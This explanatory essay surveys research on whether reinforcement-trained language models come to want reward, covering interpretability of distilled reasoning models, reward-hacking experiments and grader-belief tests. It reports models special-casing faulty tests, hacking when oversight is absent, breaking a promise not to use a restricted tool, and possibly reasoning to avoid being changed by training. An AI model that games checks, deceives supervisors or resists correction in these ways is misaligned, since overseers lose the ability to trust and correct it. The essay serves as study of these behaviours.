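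In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the results concern fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. In each layer, they kept the original model's MLP, which processes each position separately, and trained a small add-on to supply what fine-tuning had changed in it. The add-ons have about 229,000 features in total, each representing a piece of the change.

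In one trace, the distilled model correctly works out that the answer to an AIME problem is 70, and its most likely next token is "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which features contributed to this prediction. The largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words, which depended mainly on the original model's computations and on features that respond to formatting markers in the prompt. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and none of the add-on features seemed to correspond to checking or doubting the answer. Training had apparently made the model more likely to produce hesitation words without linking them to mistakes.

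The researchers tested this account by removing and adding features. They identified 5,623 features of the two kinds, about 2.5 percent of the total. Removing them lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 percent on AIME 2025. Adding the features to a model with the distilled model's attention heads, but without its other changes, brought the frequency back to 5.5. Changing 50,000 random features had smaller effects. Adding only one kind of feature produced just 0.2 or 1.5 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, depending on the kind, so testing them separately would have missed most of their effect.

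The account is still incomplete, because the original model might do some checking of its own that the add-ons don't capture. The method also doesn't explain what changed in the attention heads, which an error signal from an earlier line would have to travel through.

To show that reinforcement learning taught a model to check its work, a researcher would need to trace how a mistake produces an internal signal, how that signal triggers a check, and how the check leads to a corrected answer. Comparing the base and RL models would show which of these links training strengthened, and a second training run would show whether the same links strengthen again. The explanation should also make new predictions. For example, if training strengthened the link between the error signal and the word "Wait", cutting that link should reduce checks after mistakes but leave checks after correct lines mostly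 unchanged.

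## Judging claims about what the model is trying to do

Even a complete account of how a mistake triggers a check would not show what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve by checking. It might aim to be right or to score well, or it might check out of habit, with no aim. Training rarely distinguishes between these, because a correct answer usually also scores well.

To test such claims, we need a definition of wanting. We can say that a model wants something if it tends to choose whatever it believes will bring that thing about. A model that wants reward would then change its behaviour when its beliefs about scoring change. This definition is about choices, so it doesn't require an internal part that represents the goal, and it implies nothing about feelings.

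### Does training make a model want reward?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained model aims for. One of his examples is a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its internal computations are about recognising, reaching for and carrying rubbish. The training update strengthens those computations. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already having them and acting on them. If the robot later discovers a button that triggers updates, it has no particular reason to press it, and doing so might even change the robot so that it no longer clears rubbish.

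Turner rejects the common objection that training should produce models that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, people should try to have as many children as possible, because evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't. Selection also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours a robot that seeks red objects just as strongly as one that seeks reward.

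Turner describes reward as a chisel that carves habits of thought into a model. This is a claim about mechanism, and it doesn't follow from the policy gradient. An update makes the tokens of a rewarded trace more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the computation that produced them. If a model calculates that 3 × 14 is 42, for example, the update might make it more likely to recall the answer next time instead of calculating it. Turner acknowledges that his claim depends on how updates interact with the existing weights, and he expects existing lines of thought to be the easiest to strengthen. That is plausible, but confirming it would require looking inside the model before and after training.

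In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) makes a weaker claim that avoids this problem. He compares reinforcement learning to breeding only from the dogs that sit on command, without giving any dog a biscuit. In an experiment with the game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had selected actions that reached the coin, and an agent could produce those actions either by seeking the coin or by always going right.

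Viewing reward as selection supports a functional claim, because it connects rewards to behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. But Ringer also thinks a model obviously won't learn the goal of getting more reward, since it never sees any reward. This doesn't follow. A student can work towards a grade before seeing it, and a language model that has read about reinforcement learning can often guess how its answer will be scored. If these guesses shape its answers and the answers score well, training can strengthen the guessing.

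Turner conceded much of this in 2025. He had assumed that a model wouldn't know about reward early in training, but language models do. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

### Cheating on tests

Some critics say Turner's argument applies only to an older kind of reinforcement learning, and language models do aim for reward. Their main evidence is reward hacking, such as when a coding model writes a program that returns the expected test outputs instead of solving the problem.

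*Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use "reward hacking" to mean either exploiting a flawed reward during training or cheating on a task set in the prompt. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model might learn to flatter because flattery scores well, without cheating on any task. It might also cheat on a task even though its training never rewarded cheating.

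Turner replies to critics that special-casing tests doesn't show that a model wants reward, and suggests elsewhere that the model may be optimising for something like passing the tests. A model that wanted the reward signal itself should be willing to tamper with it given the chance. Anthropic tested this by gradually nudging Claude towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong and general desire for reward, but a model that wanted reward might hold back because it expected to be caught or because it never considered tampering.

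A trace that mentions reward is ambiguous too. Turner gives four readings of a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its pre-training data. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. And as noted earlier, a written step doesn't always affect what the model does next.

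An intermediate view is that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what graders reward than to what users intend. Its proponents say that these models sometimes complete tasks in strange new ways that training never specifically rewarded. A fixed habit wouldn't easily explain that, but a desire to pass the tests would explain it just as well as a desire for reward.

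### Different motives, one training record

The behavioural selection model, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why the training record can't settle the dispute. It treats a language model's decisions as the product of many patterns of thought that compete for influence. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Very different motives can cause behaviour that leads training to strengthen them equally.

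Suppose a coding model trains on 100 problems, five of which have an incorrect test that correct code would fail. A model whose goal is to write correct code gets full marks on 95 problems. A model would get full marks on all 100 if its goal were to pass the tests, to get a high score, or to gain lasting influence by getting a high score. Training favours these three goals over writing correct code, but it can't select among them because all three earn the same score.

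The table shows what a capable model with each motive would do if it had no other.

| Situation | Wants correct code | Wants to pass the tests | Wants a high score | Wants lasting influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the tests are correct | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Writes correct code |
| One test is wrong and counts towards the score | Writes correct code | Special-cases the test | Special-cases the test | Special-cases the test |
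| One test is wrong, and the model believes the tests don't count | Writes correct code | Special-cases the test | Does what it thinks will score | Does what it thinks will keep it in use |
| A high score is on offer for conduct that would get the model withdrawn | Has no reason to accept | Has no reason to accept | Accepts | Declines |

Only the last two rows separate the motives that score perfectly in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that in real systems, too, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

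A model could also reach a perfect score with several narrow motives, such as special-casing tests in Python and agreeing with the user in conversation. Such combinations work less well on unfamiliar problems, so training on sufficiently varied problems favours more general motives.

There are arguments about which general motive is most likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning to seek a high score only while doing so serves that goal. Training never uses this condition, so it might disappear and leave a model that just seeks the score. The opposing argument is that a great many long-term goals are possible, and nearly all of them would lead a model to seek a high score for now. Neither argument is evidence about a particular model.

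Training also doesn't run until only the best-scoring motives are left. Training can't strengthen special-casing in a model that never tries it, so the model's motive to write correct code could survive even if the tests are flawed. The behavioural selection model leaves out how a language model's aims might change when it reflects on them, which the clarification calls the most important omission.

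### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

If a checker could identify every hack and reject it, it might seem that training would have to make hacking rarer. Reward in that case would go only to honest work. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a project that Turner mentored, produced a counterexample using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training data came from GPT-4o-mini in three steps:

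1. The researchers gave the model coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing them, or it would get no reward. With this prompt, 28 percent of its solutions were hacks.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a language model as a judge to filter out any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final set had 146 honest solutions, each with its reasoning trace.
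3. They deleted the system prompt that encouraged hacking and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what was left.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the honest solutions with the system prompt left in, and that copy hacked less than the original.

They also fine-tuned other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in.

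The reasoning traces suggest why. A language model judged that 50 percent of them mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified one of the tests as wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. In its trace, the model wrote about adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote that it would start with the correct logic, and the program it submitted did not include the workaround.

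Both copies trained on honest answers, so the answers alone can't explain why one hacked more and the other less. Training apparently strengthened the reasoning along with the answers. Fine-tuning changes a model most where the text is unlikely given the prompt. With the system prompt in place, remarks about passing tests are likely, so training on them changes the model little. Without it, the model learns to bring up the tests unprompted. It then thinks about the tests more often on new problems, which sometimes leads to a hack.

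Reinforcement learning also strengthens the whole trace when it gives every token equal credit. But it normally samples and trains with the same prompt, and it penalises failed attempts. If thinking about tests often led to hacks and a perfect checker rejected those hacks, training would discourage that kind of thinking. The researchers say that their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

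Another possible explanation for the result is that models can pass traits to copies of themselves through training text that seems unrelated to those traits. This transfer usually fails between different models, so it can't fully explain an effect that also appeared in other models. It may still contribute, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data.

Filtering may also have distorted the data. If a problem offers no natural way to hack, mentioning the tests may be as close to hacking as the model gets, and such solutions pass the filter. Taking the best of ten attempts reduces this bias by keeping honest solutions to problems where the model usually hacks, but it can't do so where all ten attempts were hacks.

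Finally, the deleted prompt could have influenced the model through the code itself. The obvious way to check is to fine-tune on the programs without their traces. If hacking still increased, the written reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable, and that it would also be valuable to rewrite the traces to remove any mention of tests.

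Turner counts the result as a success for his picture of reward as a chisel. The result supports the part about written reasoning, because that reasoning affected what the model did later even though every answer was honest. It doesn't show that training strengthened the internal computation that produced the reasoning. It also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model wants reward, because a model with a habit of thinking about tests could hack just as often.

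### From one kind of cheating to another

If learning to cheat in one way makes a model cheat in others, it has learned something more general than that one way of cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned models to hack on tasks where hacking did minor harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Models fine-tuned only on tasks without oversight also hacked more when they had to evade oversight to do so, with their success rate rising from 23 to 50 percent. GPT-4.1 generalised more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

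The second training set didn't include evading oversight, so those models weren't just repeating behaviour they had been trained on. But all the tasks were synthetic and similarly structured, so the models may have learned that exploiting the flaw is the expected move in scenarios of this form.

A 2025 study led by Anthropic's Monte MacDiarmid found that training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and explain it as the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. Alternatively, a model trained to cheat may start to act like the kind of character who cheats, without thinking about graders.

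One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that a model that cheats is following its instructions. This is roughly the reverse of the perfect-labels experiment, in which researchers removed a prompt that would have explained the suspicious reasoning. What a model learns from a text evidently depends on the prompt it comes with, even when the text and its score stay the same. This is a problem for any claim about the model's motives that rests only on which outputs were rewarded.

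Cheating can also be confined to one setting. Anthropic researchers found a model that pursued reward hacks in coding but behaved well in conversation.

### Reasoning about graders and training

Some models reason explicitly about how they will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from versions of o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. One late version was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

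On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and targeted it with their final action in 39 to 42 percent. At least some of those actions therefore came without any explicit discussion of the grader, and searching the traces for such discussion would miss them.

Evidence from inside a model helps in judging what it is trying to do. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, even though neither the prompt nor the trace mentioned grading. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using the representation to some extent. But it could have been using the representation to work out what the task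 required, without wanting the grader's approval.

A model could also reason about how training affects it. Højmark and colleagues point out that it might seek the grader's approval only to protect some other goal.

If a model reasons about how to avoid being changed by training, and this affects what it writes, it is influencing its own training. A high score would then be even weaker evidence of its aims, because the model might be giving the rewarded answer to avoid being changed. But a trace containing this reasoning would be as ambiguous as one that mentions reward. The model might write it because it wants to keep its goals, or because it has read many discussions of AI systems that want to keep theirs.

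### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* continues a dispute about Claude Opus, which some users find too eager to appear successful. One side points out that Opus readily agrees that users dislike this but almost never stops, so it seems to be acting on an urge rather than pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. The other side replies that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites work by Højmark's group.

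The work by Højmark and colleagues comes closest to separating the motives experimentally. A simple version would state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models often recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts.

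They fine-tuned two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Neither set describes a model acting on them, so the copies have no example to imitate. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers comprehensions}) - R(\text{users prefer comprehensions})$$

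where $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need two opposing preferences because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In an earlier version with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used them.

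To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which party each version had been trained to please. They also measured a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues found a much smaller change in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly.

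Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the o3 training run. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions of the model were just more easily swayed by documents. The choices were matters of style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. A habit of using one kind of quotation mark wouldn't reverse when the grader's supposed preference did.

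The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The documents gave one copy the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and gave the other copy the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which Højmark and colleagues found that the model broke its promise:

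| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing as when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, they were about twice as high. The late version's large gap came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it break the promise less often. When it believed the grader rewarded finishing, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time, which was close to its rate before it read any documents.

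This is strong evidence that the late version's choices depended on its beliefs about the grader, at least in these tasks. It is weaker evidence about what in the training caused that dependence, because both versions come from a single run and there was no control run with scores unrelated to the answers. The documents could also favour one party in ways the researchers didn't notice.

The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The researchers call a model reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to avoid being modified. The offer in the last row of the earlier table could distinguish these motives. Developers would promise a high score for conduct that would get the model withdrawn, and the model would have to believe them. A model that values the score for its own sake should accept, while one that is protecting its future influence should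 decline.

Researchers need a different experiment to tell whether the model wants to pass the tests or get a high score. One copy of the model could read documents saying that the visible tests determine its score, and another could read that graders ignore those tests and review the code for correctness. Both would then get problems with a faulty test. If the model wants to pass the tests, both copies should special-case the faulty test. If it wants a high score, only the first copy should. Researchers would need to repeat this with several kinds of task, because a model that pursues the score in coding may not do so in conversation.
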